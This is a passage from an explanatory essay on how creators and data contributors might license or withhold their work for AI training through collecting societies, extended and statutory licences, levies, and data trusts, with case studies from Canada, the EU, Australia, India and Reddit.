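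Members of the group could claim money, object, or leave and sue separately, but they did not vote on the terms. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had already trained. The settlement covers only past conduct. It does not license future training or restrict what Anthropic may do with its models. The authors received a large collective payment, but no organisation remains to audit Anthropic or negotiate over its next model on their behalf.

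The case shows that legal risk can make a developer pay even when the training itself is fair use. But the risk came from piracy, which a developer can avoid next time by buying the books.

### When universities stopped paying

A dispute over university copying in Canada is a warning from before generative AI. Access Copyright, which licenses the copying of published works in English-speaking Canada, used to charge universities C$3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus ten cents a page for course packs. In 2010 it asked the Copyright Board, which sets tariffs, to approve a flat C$45 per student. York University in Toronto paid under an interim tariff until August 2011 and then stopped. Many other universities also decided to do without a licence. They relied partly on "fair dealing", Canada's narrower counterpart to fair use. Parliament added education to the permitted purposes of fair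 dealing in 2012.

Access Copyright sued York University for the unpaid fees and won at first, but in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the tariff did not bind a university that chose not to take the licence. The court saw tariffs as protecting users from the market power of societies, by capping what a society can charge those who choose to take a licence.

A university that copies too much without a licence still infringes copyright, but Access Copyright could not sue for infringement because its members had given it only non-exclusive rights. The individual authors and publishers would have had to sue themselves, often over a chapter worth a few dollars. The court declined to say whether York's copying guidelines were fair, although it criticised the lower courts' reasoning on that question.

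The universities' refusal to pay led to the 80% fall in Canadian income that the head of Australia's Copyright Agency cited to defend its Future Fund. In 2023, Access Copyright announced that it would cut staff. The universities reply that they pay publishers directly for digital books and journals, and that these purchases often include permission to copy. Those payments may well go to different people, since a novelist or small press whose work appeared in course packs has no journal subscription to sell.

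Quebec's own society, Copibec, had more success against Laval University, which had also stopped paying. Copibec brought a class action, and in 2018 Laval agreed to pay almost C$2 million and take the licence again. A society for AI training would need similar power to sue on behalf of its members, or a developer could ignore its tariff, as York did.

### What refusal takes away

Even where the law requires permission, refusing it has little effect if the developer can replace the works. In a filing in a lawsuit brought by music publishers, Anthropic says it had to collect essentially all publicly available web text to train a general-purpose model, and that it gathered lyrics only as a byproduct (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). The publishers answer that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, its fair-use defence fails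 (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

Each argument may help one side in court but hurt the same side in negotiations. If lyrics hardly matter to the model, Anthropic has less excuse for copying them, but the publishers have less leverage from withholding them. If lyrics matter a great deal, Anthropic can argue more convincingly that it had to copy them, but the publishers can ask for a high fee.

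The judge has not settled the issue. In October she seemed open to finding that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). In November Anthropic won dismissal of related claims over more than 20,000 songs, though the publishers may amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

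Developers have several kinds of substitute, including text that nobody can withhold. In 2025 researchers led by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, trained models only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. They are far weaker than today's best models, but the result suggests that a developer can get quite far without protected books. Withdrawing a large group of works together would hurt a developer more than the effect of withdrawing each member's works separately suggests, as the example of the three songwriters showed.

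Another substitute is synthetic data, training material written by other models. It works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and less well for reporting new events. A model that has learned from protected works can also produce millions of pages for training its successors. A society that wants to influence those successors would therefore need its licence to cover synthetic data as well as the original works.

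A developer's strongest substitute for a licence may be the copy it already has. If a novelist withdraws her books in 2027, a company that collected them in 2023 may still have the files, and withdrawal will not remove the books' influence from its existing models. Members can more credibly threaten to withhold future work, especially if they are journalists, because a model cannot provide tomorrow's news without a source. Members who no longer write have much less leverage unless a court orders the developer to delete its copies.

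APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, has said that no major AI platform had sought a licence there. It has an interest in selling licences, but its statement is consistent with the lack of large customers in Europe. Australia has no general fair-use exception, and in October 2025 its government ruled out adding an exception for text and data mining. Developers still have little reason to ask permission if they train abroad and Australian courts cannot reach that copying. The law may change again, since Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, mentions growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia.

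### When the largest owners make their own deals

In 2024 Universal Music, the largest record company, joined Sony and Warner in suing the AI music company Udio. In October 2025 Universal and Udio settled, and Udio agreed to build a subscription service trained on licensed music. It also stopped users from downloading the songs they had made, which angered many of them.

A rightsholder can get more than money from a developer. Universal changed how people could use Udio's product before the new service opened. It could do this because Udio was a small company that needed popular music and faced potentially ruinous damages. A lawsuit over nine lyrics puts much less pressure on OpenAI, which can stay in business without those lyrics.

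Deals like this can weaken a society. In the earlier example, its songs were worth €10 million to the developer. If the three largest owners license half of them directly, the rest may be worth much less than €5 million, because the developer already has plenty of similar music. If the remaining songs add only €3 million, that becomes the most the society can get, however strong its legal case. The owners who left might also have been the only members who could afford a long lawsuit.

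Direct deals can also help smaller owners who have none, because lawyers can cite the deals as evidence of a licensing market. The deals therefore raise a developer's legal risk while reducing its need for the remaining works. A society could limit direct deals by asking its largest members for an exclusive mandate to license their works for AI training, but they would probably agree only if they expected to earn more through the society than alone.

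### How payment can weaken the threat to leave

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a market in which paying contributors removes one of their protections. In this market, a platform such as a stock-photo site sells creators' work alongside images generated by AI trained on that work.

There are two creators, one better than the other. Consumers' tastes lie evenly along a line with a creator at each end, and consumers are less satisfied with a creator's work the further her style is from their taste. The AI can match any taste exactly if it has trained on both creators' work, and better training material improves its quality. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI content. Creators keep a fixed share of their own sales and incur a cost to stay on the platform. If a creator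 leaves, she takes her training data with her.

Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. In the first, creators must let the platform train on their work without payment. In the second, they can refuse training, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally. The table shows the results of applying the paper's formulas to the values from its illustration, with 1,000 consumers. Prices and incomes are in the model's units, and incomes are shown before subtracting the cost of staying.

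| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of AI content | – | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Buyers of the lower-quality creator's work | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of the higher-quality creator's work | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers of AI content | – | 602 | 925 |
| Lower-quality creator's income | 10.3 | 5.2 | 76.3 |
| Higher-quality creator's income | 35.1 | 36.7 | 90.4 |

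Without payment, the lower-quality creator's only income is from sales. If her sales fall too far, she leaves and the AI gets worse. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to sell to 49 people, which brings in 5.2, just enough to cover her cost of staying.

When the creator is paid, her share of the AI revenue covers that cost many times over. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' work to 0.625 and she loses all her customers. The AI is no better or cheaper than before. She could refuse to let the AI train on her work, but at these prices she would lose her AI income without winning back any customers.

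The difference grows as AI improves. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI content but does not change the price of creators' work, so their sales stay the same. With payment, it keeps moving customers to AI content until neither creator sells anything. Both creators still earn more than they would without payment. Consumers lose because they pay more for creators' work or switch to AI content, which the platform prices at the most they would pay. In this example the platform's profit also falls by about 9%, so it would pay only if the law required it.

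Contributors who care only about income should welcome this result, but those who want people to keep seeing their work might not. Payment also gives creators more to lose by leaving. The lower-quality creator loses nothing, after costs, if she leaves the unpaid platform, but more than 70 if she leaves the paid one. Members who depend on AI royalties might similarly be reluctant to support a boycott over military use.

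The model's assumptions limit how far this applies to collecting societies. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaving may matter less if the platform keeps permanent rights to old work, in which case unpaid creators would have little protection to lose. The model also has only two creators, so each is much harder to replace than one songwriter among 100,000. A society that could withdraw everyone's work would be closer to a creator in the model.

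The platform in the model also sets the price of human work, as a stock-photo site might. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, so it could not push readers towards ChatGPT in the same way. The result also weakens when consumers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, because the lower-quality creator then regains some customers. If the platform instead pays creators according to how much they contribute to AI quality, a creator whose data helps very little may earn too little to stay.

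The paper is a theoretical model without data on real creators, and it does not consider whether payment would encourage them to produce new work. An economic study of copyright and AI, published by the European Parliament in 2025, focused more on that question. It considered the risks that unpaid training would discourage the human work on which future models depend and that refusals would deprive developers of useful data. It favoured a statutory licence.

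Together, the two studies suggest that a statutory licence might give contributors a steady income and keep them creating, but would remove the threat to withdraw that protects sales in Luo and colleagues' unpaid market. Contributors would then need another source of influence, such as conditions written into the law.

### Bargaining together

If several societies negotiate separately, a developer can sign with the one that has the weakest conditions and use that deal as a precedent. In 2026 the French commission that supervises collecting societies recommended that seven of them agree on common principles for dealing with AI. Such principles might require a minimum standard of disclosure or a new licence for each model. They would be most useful where a developer needs several kinds of rights at once. The developer of a film model, for example, may need rights to scripts, music, images and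 performances, and so would find a common condition hard to avoid.

Agreements between societies can break competition law, which prohibits competitors from fixing prices or jointly refusing to deal. Agreeing on how developers should report their training data is less risky than agreeing on a fee. The risk is also lower when the societies represent different kinds of work, since a composer and a screenwriter rarely compete for the same customer.

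New groups of contributors are more exposed to competition law than established societies. In the CBS case, the US Supreme Court accepted that a blanket licence could be lawful partly because it gave users something no songwriter could offer alone. A thousand illustrators who only agree on a minimum price offer nothing comparable. Established societies in Europe also accept supervision and limits on their freedom to refuse licences, which helps to justify their market power, but an informal group has no such safeguards.

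A 1990 Supreme Court ruling against a group of Washington lawyers shows how serious the antitrust risk is. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though the fees had been very low and better pay might have improved the defence of poor people. American law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but most writers and musicians who sell their own work are independent contractors, so the exemption does not cover them.

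The European Commission has been more accommodating. Its 2022 guidelines let self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively over working conditions in some circumstances, and they recognise that authors and performers may bargain this way with those who commission or use their work. It is less clear whether the guidelines would protect a million forum users bargaining over posts they wrote years ago.

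A new group could reduce its risk under competition law by offering a real joint licence, handling reporting and payment, and accepting non-exclusive mandates even though they weaken its bargaining position. A group that mainly plans to block training until developers negotiate would face more risk, because competition law targets joint refusals.

American law may give more protection to a refusal that has nothing to do with money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county who sought racial equality rather than a commercial advantage. The Court did not extend that protection to the Washington lawyers' boycott, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Contributors who withheld their work only to stop its use in surveillance might therefore have a better defence than contributors who wanted higher fees, but they could lose that defence if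 they also asked for more money.

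## Licences that cover people who never joined

A voluntary collective licence covers only works whose owners have signed up. Smaller creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, according to Wolters Kluwer's blog series. Owners who haven't joined can still sue a developer that bought the licence.

Legislators can extend licensing to people who never joined a society in two ways. An extended collective licence lets a society license their works unless they opt out, so silence counts as consent. A statutory licence permits use without the owners' consent, and they cannot refuse it.

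### An answer to a problem in Nordic radio

Extended licensing began with public broadcasters, according to *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025). Around 1960, the Nordic broadcasters had agreements with their national music societies, but these covered only the societies' members. Finding every other composer would have cost too much, so the broadcasters played the music without checking. The societies accepted this and promised to cover any damages claimed by nonmembers. But the broadcasts were still illegal, and the broadcasters risked criminal penalties.

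The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence. Rightsholders' organisations and the committee drafting the law rejected this as too great an intrusion on authors' rights and unfair to other users. Both then supported a proposal to extend a broadcaster's agreement with a representative society, by law, to similar works by authors outside the society. Those authors could claim payment or forbid the use. The Swedish law professor Svante Bergström gave the model its name.

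Axhamn, who teaches law at Lund University, thinks the same model could be a fair way to license AI training.

### From members to outsiders

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states adopt the Nordic model or something similar, but only for well-defined uses where asking each owner for permission is so impractical that a licence is unlikely. Wolters Kluwer considers this a good description of AI training.

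Suppose a country has 10,000 novelists, 6,000 of whom belong to its writers' society, and a developer wants to train on all their novels. The licence would involve six steps:

1. The society shows that its mandates make it sufficiently representative, both for novels and for the right it wants to license. Its 6,000 members would not help much if only 300 had authorised AI training.
2. The state approves the society or the scheme, if national law requires this. In Denmark the culture ministry approves the society. British regulations from 2014 also require informed consent from a substantial proportion of the society's members.
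3. The society negotiates a price and conditions with the developer.
4. The society publicises the licence for a reasonable period before the developer uses outsiders' works. It does not have to write to each novelist.
5. The law extends the licence to the 4,000 outsiders, and the society must treat them and its members equally.
6. Any outsider can exclude her novels at any time, by a procedure that has to be easy and effective.

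If the developer pays €2 million and the society keeps 15% for costs, equal shares would give each of the 10,000 novelists €170. But if only 500 outsiders come forward, €595,000 remains unclaimed. EU law generally lets a society's general assembly decide what to do with money the society hasn't been able to distribute for three years. Outsiders can't vote in the assembly, and the people who can may benefit when outsiders don't claim their shares.

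Extended licensing can also give a society more bargaining power. The society can offer the developer nearly every novel in the country and protection from most lawsuits, which is worth more than its members' novels alone. Any conditions it wins also apply to outsiders' works, so a ban on surveillance would cover all 10,000 novelists. If the society refuses to sign, there is no agreement to extend, and the developer has to approach the owners itself.

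### Spain's draft decree

The EU's text and data mining exception complicates these licences, because a national scheme cannot override it. If the exception covers AI training, the scheme could cover only owners who have reserved their rights. A songwriter who had already opted out of mining would have to opt out again to stay out of the licence, which Wolters Kluwer calls a double opt-out.

The Nordic legislators presumed consent from composers who had said nothing, whereas a European AI scheme would presume it from people who had already objected by reserving their rights. Some of them may have done so only to be paid, but the reservation doesn't show which ones.

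Wolters Kluwer describes several other difficulties. A national licence applies only in the country that adopts it, so a developer might need 27 of them. If the licence covers only copying for training, the developer remains liable when its model repeats a passage word for word. Extending the licence to outputs would solve this but intrude further on owners' rights. A developer that already has direct deals with publishers might also pay twice for the same works.

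Spain was the first EU country to try a scheme designed for generative AI. Its government published a draft royal decree in November 2024 that would have let societies grant extended licences for training. If an owner opted out, the developer would have had ten working days to stop using her works. The draft did not explain how a developer could do this for a model already on the market.

The government withdrew the draft two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. Collecting societies, however, preferred extended licensing, according to Wolters Kluwer's account of a Council of the European Union questionnaire to governments. The two groups' interests differ because a society gains a larger repertoire and more fees to administer, while an author who never joined gains a small payment and has to opt out if she objects.

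### The three-step test

A statutory licence has to satisfy the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under the test, countries may permit copying without the owner's consent only in certain special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer applies these conditions to AI training one by one.

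The first condition is hard to meet because a training licence could cover almost any work that a computer can read. A World Trade Organization panel, interpreting a similar test in a trade treaty, required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow. But exceptions for private copying also cover enormous numbers of works and have survived. So a precise definition of who may train, and for what purpose, might satisfy the condition.

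The second condition depends on which uses the licence permits. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the test should be applied to the market for each individual work. If developers paid €100 million for 50 million works, each work would earn €2, which hardly matters to its normal exploitation. This is convincing for one work but leaves out the market that owners could create by licensing their works together. The condition is also harder to meet if the licence covers outputs, because outputs can compete directly with the originals.

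On the third condition, Senftleben accepts that fair payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice, provided authors can still opt out. A statutory licence removes that option. Wolters Kluwer doubts that any payment could compensate authors for being unable to stop uses they object to, and concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass the test would probably be too narrow to give developers legal certainty.

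The third condition therefore gives some legal support to a right to refuse, but not to a right to shape what the developer does. An author could satisfy herself that her novels were out of the training data and still have no say in who the developer sold the model to.

### A levy on outputs and India's mandatory licence

Senftleben warns that requiring payment before training imposes the cost at the wrong stage and may hold back innovation. In 2023 he proposed collecting the money later, through a levy on AI systems whose literary and artistic output can replace human work. The money would go to collecting societies' social and cultural funds to support human authors.

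A levy of 1% on a company with €500 million in relevant revenue would raise €5 million a year. Nobody would have to trace which novels influenced which answers, and a developer would owe the money even if it had trained abroad or under a copyright exception. But the society might give a grant to a young playwright whose work was not used in training and nothing to a novelist whose books were. The levy would also give neither writer any power over the model, although they could have a say in how the society spends the money.

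In December 2025, a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a more direct scheme: a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would pay a share of revenue once they commercialised their systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and distribute it through existing societies. Creators outside those societies could register their works to be paid.

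The US government, the creative industries and technology companies opposed the proposal, and India has not moved forward with it, according to a letter from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of rightsholders' groups that opposes such licences. The letter quotes Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, which warned in February 2026 that legislating without first studying the market could displace commercial deals that already work. Rightsholders can object to a statutory licence because they lose the power to refuse, and technology companies can object because they may have to pay for works they hoped to use for free.

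The schemes differ in how they treat an owner who does nothing and in who can make demands on the developer. Under mandatory collective management, the law requires owners to act through a society, which can still refuse the developer a licence.

| Scheme | An owner who does nothing | Who can refuse | Who can set conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Is left out | Each owner and the society | The society, by negotiation |
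| Extended collective licence | Is included | Each owner, by opting out, and the society | The society, by negotiation |
| Mandatory collective management | Is included | Only the society | The society, by negotiation |
| Statutory licence | Is included | Nobody | Legislators, or a tribunal if the law allows |
| Levy on outputs | May benefit from a fund | Nobody can refuse the levy; other law governs training | Legislators |

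### What the European Parliament asked for

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, asking the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators and small companies. The EU's intellectual property office would support the process. Rightsholders would still decide whether to license their works and at what price, and developers would have to respect a refusal.

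The resolution also opposes letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. It calls for good-faith negotiations to determine what the works are worth. But it asks the Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past uses where no licensing market yet existed.

The European Parliament was more flexible about news. It suggested that a collecting society might be presumed to represent publishers and journalists when AI systems use their articles after training, for example to answer questions about current events. Publishers and journalists could still choose to license individually. This would add something close to extended licensing to a scheme that the resolution calls voluntary.

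The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, because voluntary licences don't cover people who haven't joined a collecting society. The Parliament tries to give developers more reason to buy licences by asking for a legal presumption that a model used protected works if its developer hasn't met its transparency duties. A developer might then buy a licence to avoid having to prove in court which works it hadn't used.

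### Australia's dispute

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception but kept consulting on other changes, including a new paid collective licensing framework for AI. The law firm MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* describes the consultation as the first serious attention to that idea. The Copyright Agency, which earns fees from voluntary collective and statutory licences, told the government's advisory group in its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2026) that Australian law already allowed both, as well as direct licences.

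In January 2026 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended watching how the licensing market developed before considering an exception (Lagonsin, 2026, *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI*). In early July the music society APRA AMCOS led a delegation to Parliament and published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures (AdNews, 2026, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations*). *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that AI companies were meanwhile proposing a fund for creative workers, and that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock market listing.

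On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian works without the artist's control, including control of the price, and that anything less was theft. Both houses of Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August.

In September the independent senator David Pocock made public a confidential government paper called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the paper's two options. Under the first, a developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner had not "digitally protected". Under the second, developers would make deals with collecting societies and other rightsholder organisations, which could also license the works of non-members in the same industry. Owners could again opt out by protecting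 their works digitally.

The second option, a form of extended licensing, would give a songwriter outside APRA AMCOS at least the chance of a payment and conditions negotiated by people in her own trade. Under the first option, deals made by a few large companies would make everyone else's work available too. A small publisher without a deal might have no terms to enforce and only a possible claim on a fund.

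Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the plans "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The Greens and Pocock also objected. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while copyright remained an obstacle. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, replied that developers should say what they needed and negotiate a price.

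In a coalition letter published by the publishers' lobby News/Media Alliance (2026), foreign rightsholders also argued that both a funding pool and extended licensing would let developers take works without permission and would destroy the voluntary market. They said the United States does not allow unfettered training without negotiation, which goes further than American courts have ruled. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British group of creators' organisations, signed a separate letter against an opt-out, according to its *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

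The Digital Creators Coalition added that a fund only for Australians would break a trade agreement with the United States, because countries that promise "national treatment" must treat foreign authors no worse than their own. This is a serious problem for any national payment scheme. Opening the fund to every author in the world could avoid a challenge, but it would leave little for Australians.

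The parliamentary committee tabled its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. In Recommendation 31, it asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to receive payment from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. It also recommends disclosure of training data and protection against AI imitations of people. Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the report doesn't specify how the payments would work. The committee wants to strengthen copyright while keeping Australia attractive to AI investors.

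The governing Labor Party won the opposition Coalition's support for a copyright change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Cash had attacked both September options, so the recommendation's vagueness may have made agreement easier. The music industry still opposed any change to the law. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work, and said the way to give developers certainty was an ordinary licence.

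The recommendations are not law, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027. She also points out that a payment scheme would conflict with a class action that Shine Lawyers began investigating four days before the report. The scheme would allow training if the developer pays, while the claimants would argue that training should not have happened without consent.

By APRA AMCOS's own account, no major AI platform has asked for a licence in four years, although opponents of the scheme say that the market is working. The right to refuse has so far brought songwriters no licence fees from these companies. It may still give them some power, since the companies are lobbying to change the law, presumably because it restricts them.

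### Is such a scheme workable?

Extended licensing partly answers Samuelson's doubt that anyone could identify and pay so many owners at a reasonable cost. A developer could sign one agreement and start training without identifying anyone, but the society would still have to find the owners afterwards. If finding and paying a writer costs €5 and her share is €2, the scheme loses money on her.

A society can reduce these costs by paying only people who register, holding each person's payments until they reach a minimum, or splitting the money equally. A levy that goes into a fund avoids most individual payments. Each solution weakens the link between a person's work and her payment, and the levy removes it almost entirely. Samuelson's objection is therefore strongest against schemes that promise every contributor an accurate share.

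This objection is weaker against a scheme meant mainly to give contributors influence. A society can negotiate a surveillance ban that covers the novels of all 4,000 outsiders without finding every one of them. But it needs some reason to believe they would want the ban, or at least accept the licence that contains it.

### Speaking for people who never chose you

Courts have already considered when silence can count as consent. A French law of 2012 let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books if the author did not object within six months of the book being listed in a public database. Two writers challenged the law, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it because it did not ensure that each author learned of the plan. Article 12, adopted three years later, requires publicity but expressly does not require individual notice. It made extended licensing lawful,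 but it did not resolve the court's concern that authors cannot object to a plan they have never heard of.

An American court had faced a similar question over Google's scanning of library books. Google and groups representing authors and publishers agreed a $125 million settlement that would have let Google sell many out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given Google rights over the books of people who had not agreed. About 6,800 owners had opted out, but he did not treat the others' silence as approval.

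Samuelson was among the academic authors who objected to that settlement. Many scholars would rather have made their old books free to read than earned more from them, but the Authors Guild, which negotiated for authors, had different priorities. With AI, a society of professional novelists might likewise seek the highest fee, while a scientist outside it might want medical models to be trained on her papers for free but object to any military use.

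A society's claim to speak for non-members is most convincing when they want much the same thing as its members and can easily reverse its decision to license their work. Both conditions roughly held for Nordic composers and radio, but neither clearly holds for AI training. Forum users, scientists and novelists disagree about what models should do, and an owner who opts out after training has finished may affect only the next model.

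A high membership percentage does not guarantee that a society understands non-members. Suppose all 6,000 members in the earlier example made their living from fiction and most of the 4,000 outsiders wrote in their spare time. The society would represent 60% of novelists but might know little about the rest. It could survey a random sample of outsiders before negotiating, or reserve seats for them on a committee that approves the conditions. The directive's equal-treatment rule gives outsiders the same licence terms as members but no vote on them, so it does not replace these measures.

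Presuming that someone would help to build a weapons system is a much larger step than presuming that she would accept €170 for a use that will happen anyway. An extended licence could therefore cover non-members by default for ordinary uses, and only if they opt in for contentious ones. The developer would get a less complete licence, but the society would not have to guess what non-members want on the matters where people disagree most.

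### Authors or publishers

If an author assigned the relevant right to her publisher, the publisher decides whether the book is in the scheme. In the French case, the Court of Justice ruled that authors must be able to end the use of their works without the agreement of a publisher that held only the print rights. That helps an author who kept her digital rights, but not one who assigned all her rights to the publisher.

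Payment raises the same problem. The University of Amsterdam paper considers, as one remedy, a residual right, which is a claim to payment that an author keeps after transferring her copyright. European law already provides such a right for rentals. An author or performer who transfers the rental right in a recording or film keeps a right to fair payment, which she cannot waive.

A statutory licence that guarantees authors a share could pay them better than a voluntary licence does. For example, a journalist whose publisher owns all her articles may get nothing under a voluntary licence, whether the publisher refuses a developer or accepts its money. Under the statutory licence, she would be paid directly, and only her publisher would lose the power to refuse. A novelist who kept her rights would lose much more than the journalist, because she could no longer refuse developers herself.

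Legislators could decide who gets paid separately from who can refuse training. They could guarantee authors a share that no contract can remove and still let copyright owners refuse training. The Court of Justice's ruling against Belgium's levy suggests such a guarantee for money meant to compensate authors. Legislators could also give authors their own right to object to particular uses, whoever owns the copyright. Neither Australia's Recommendation 31 nor Article 12 does this. Both refer to rightsholders or creators without specifying which of them should decide when they disagree.

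## Contributors who hold no copyright

Most data contributors are left out however legislators divide rights between authors and publishers. ASCAP has 1.1 million members, while about 130 million people use the forum site Reddit every day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Chatbot users, patients and the workers who label training data rarely belong to a collecting society either.

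Some data contributors have no copyright in what they contribute. A worker who marks one chatbot answer as better than another has not written anything that copyright protects. Most forum posters own copyright in their longer posts, but they have already let the platform license those posts to others. Employees' work usually belongs to the employer from the start. An extended collective licence would not help contributors without copyright, since it covers only copyright owners.

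| Contributor | What she supplies | Her legal hold | Can a group pool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Prompts, corrections, ratings | Data protection law; the service's own settings | Partly, through joint complaints and lawsuits |
| Forum poster | Posts and votes | Copyright already licensed to the platform; data protection | Partly, if members also license their posts elsewhere |
| Data labeller | Labels, ratings, model answers | Her contract; labour law if she is an employee | Yes, through a union, if she is an employee |
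| Patient | Records and scans | Medical confidentiality; data protection; opt-outs in some countries | Partly, through coordinated opt-outs |
| Employee | Scripts, software, designs | Her contract; labour law | Yes, through a union |

Data protection law covers the most people. In the EU, a chatbot user can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, ask it to delete some of that data, and object if it trains on her data without her consent. These rights are hard to use collectively. In 2025 a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, partly because users could object individually.

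The rights also end when data no longer identifies anyone. A hospital that removes every identifying detail from a million scans may be able to supply them to a developer without asking the patients.

Data labellers depend mainly on their contracts, which are often with an outsourcing company rather than the developer. In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi, whose employers had done work for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, voted to form a union. Labellers whom the law treats as self-employed face the same competition-law risk as the Washington lawyers who jointly refused new cases.

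### What Reddit sold

Under Reddit's terms, a poster keeps whatever copyright she has in her posts but gives Reddit a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to other companies. In early 2024 Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over the next two to three years, and Google had agreed to pay $60 million a year, as 404 Media reported. OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit that May for an undisclosed price.

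People who post on Reddit received none of the $203 million from its data licensing deals, according to Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They describe the sum as money Reddit had already collected, but Reddit's filing described it as future income. If Reddit had divided Google's $60 million equally among 130 million daily users, each would have received about 46 cents a year.

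Posters also had no vote on the deals and could not withhold their posts from a particular licensee. They can delete a post, and Reddit says its licensees must then delete it too, but this does not change models already trained on it. Users received no shareholder votes for writing posts, though Reddit let some active users and moderators buy shares at the offer price before its stock market listing. Reddit's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2024) offered Class A shares, which carry one vote each, compared with ten for the Class B shares that insiders held.

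Reddit users had tried refusing to cooperate a year earlier, in June 2023, when volunteer moderators closed thousands of forums to protest new charges for software access to the site's data. Reddit had introduced the charges partly to make AI developers pay. It kept them and told moderators it could replace them if they did not reopen their forums.

Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so its bargaining power comes from controlling access to them, especially new ones. When it sued Anthropic in 2025, it relied on its terms of use and related claims, not on copyright.

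By July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew its Google contract, because AI answers in Google's search were taking away visitors, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google por culpa de la IA* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Reddit's shares then fell 21% after it announced no new licensing deals, although quarterly sales had risen 61% to $805 million. At that rate, Google's $60 million is less than 2% of Reddit's annual sales, so the company could afford to refuse, but its managers and investors will make that decision.

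Other platforms rarely share the money either. Jia and colleagues found 73 publicly known data deals, 24 of them with OpenAI, and found mention of sharing revenue with contributors in only six. The amount is public for just one of those six, at $2,500. The publicly known amounts for deals without revenue sharing total $677.3 million. Since the amounts for 57 of the 73 deals are not public, contributors may have received more than these figures show.

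### Organisations that could act for contributors

In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed organisations called "mediators of individual data", which would work somewhat like unions. Chatbot users, for instance, would join a mediator, which would negotiate a price and conditions with the developer, collect the royalties and pay them out to members. If the developer refused its terms, the mediator would withhold its members' data. A collecting society works in a similar way, but its members own a right they can sell, and existing law gives chatbot users very few such rights.

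In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggested a different approach, in which members would place their data protection rights in a trust. A trustee would manage those rights for them and be legally bound to put their interests before her own. A trustee acting for patients might let a university train a model to detect cancer but object when an insurer wanted the same records.

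Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different policies, so that people could choose one that suited them and switch if it disappointed them. Members would therefore influence trusts mainly by leaving. A trustee's legal duty would protect even people who never read the terms, an advantage over a society that relies on members to vote. But someone has to pay the trustee, and a trust funded by licence fees would have a reason to license more.

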